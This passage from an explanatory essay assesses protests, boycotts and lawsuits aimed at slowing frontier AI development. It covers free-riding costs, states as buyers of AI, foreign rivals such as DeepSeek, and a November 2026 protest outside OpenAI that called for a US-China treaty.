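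Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, thinks that confrontational groups can also help moderate ones. Her example is Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads. The public disliked this, but Social Change Lab concluded from its research that the protests drew attention to home insulation and helped moderate groups win policy changes. She accepts that violence can discredit a whole movement. Anton Leicht, a researcher who opposes building a mass movement, fears that respectable safety organisations will suffer by association with protesters who look like cranks. In Baron's terms, he expects the moderates' endorsement to lose more value than the radicals' threat adds.

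A more basic objection is that the harm falls on outsiders. The Israeli shoppers who boycotted cottage cheese wanted to pay less for it themselves, but a programmer who gives up a useful AI system bears the whole loss, while any reduction in the danger is spread across everyone alive. The users who brought the antitrust case even argue that a slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable. Baron's warm glow could still persuade some customers to leave, and close substitutes make leaving easy, but the substitute usually comes from another frontier developer. Moving from ChatGPT to Claude only changes which company in the race receives the money, unlike switching to better wood, which saves some forest. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US similarly criticises people who divide the developers into good and bad ones.

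This weakens boycotts more than it weakens other forms of pressure. Outsiders can still protest, refuse to work for a developer or go to court. The groups behind the November lawsuit accuse the five companies of creating a public nuisance, a legal claim that doesn't require the injured person to be a customer.

States are also customers of AI developers. Tegmark points out that several developers which once broadly prohibited military work now seek it. Governments buy AI partly to stay ahead of other governments, so they may want the capabilities that activists want to delay. Egorov and Harstad's model fits this case poorly because it assumes that the regulator and the activist want the same change. If the regulator is also a buyer who wants faster progress, a boycott may prompt the government to help the target. Security breaches complicate this, because a state that depends on a developer's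 systems has its own reasons to want them under control.

Foreign rivals are the hardest problem, because protesters in London and San Francisco have little leverage over companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, whose customers and staff are mostly elsewhere. If foreign developers took up half of the work that American ones gave up, a pause would reduce the total by only half as much as it appeared to. The reduction could be larger if the foreign companies depend on copying the leaders' methods, since a pause would leave them less to copy. China's state media have criticised the American proposals, and *China Daily* presented them as a response to growing Chinese competition.

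Some activists protest at AI companies to demand action that only governments can take. On November 14, 2026, about 150 people gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters at a protest organised by Trazzi's movement. One of them, the former software engineer Zack M. Davis, said that if Anthropic alone slowed down, OpenAI would take the lead, and that if the United States alone did, China would. Enikos' *«Stop The AI Race»* reports that the protesters wanted Presidents Trump and Xi to negotiate a treaty banning AI that exceeds human abilities.
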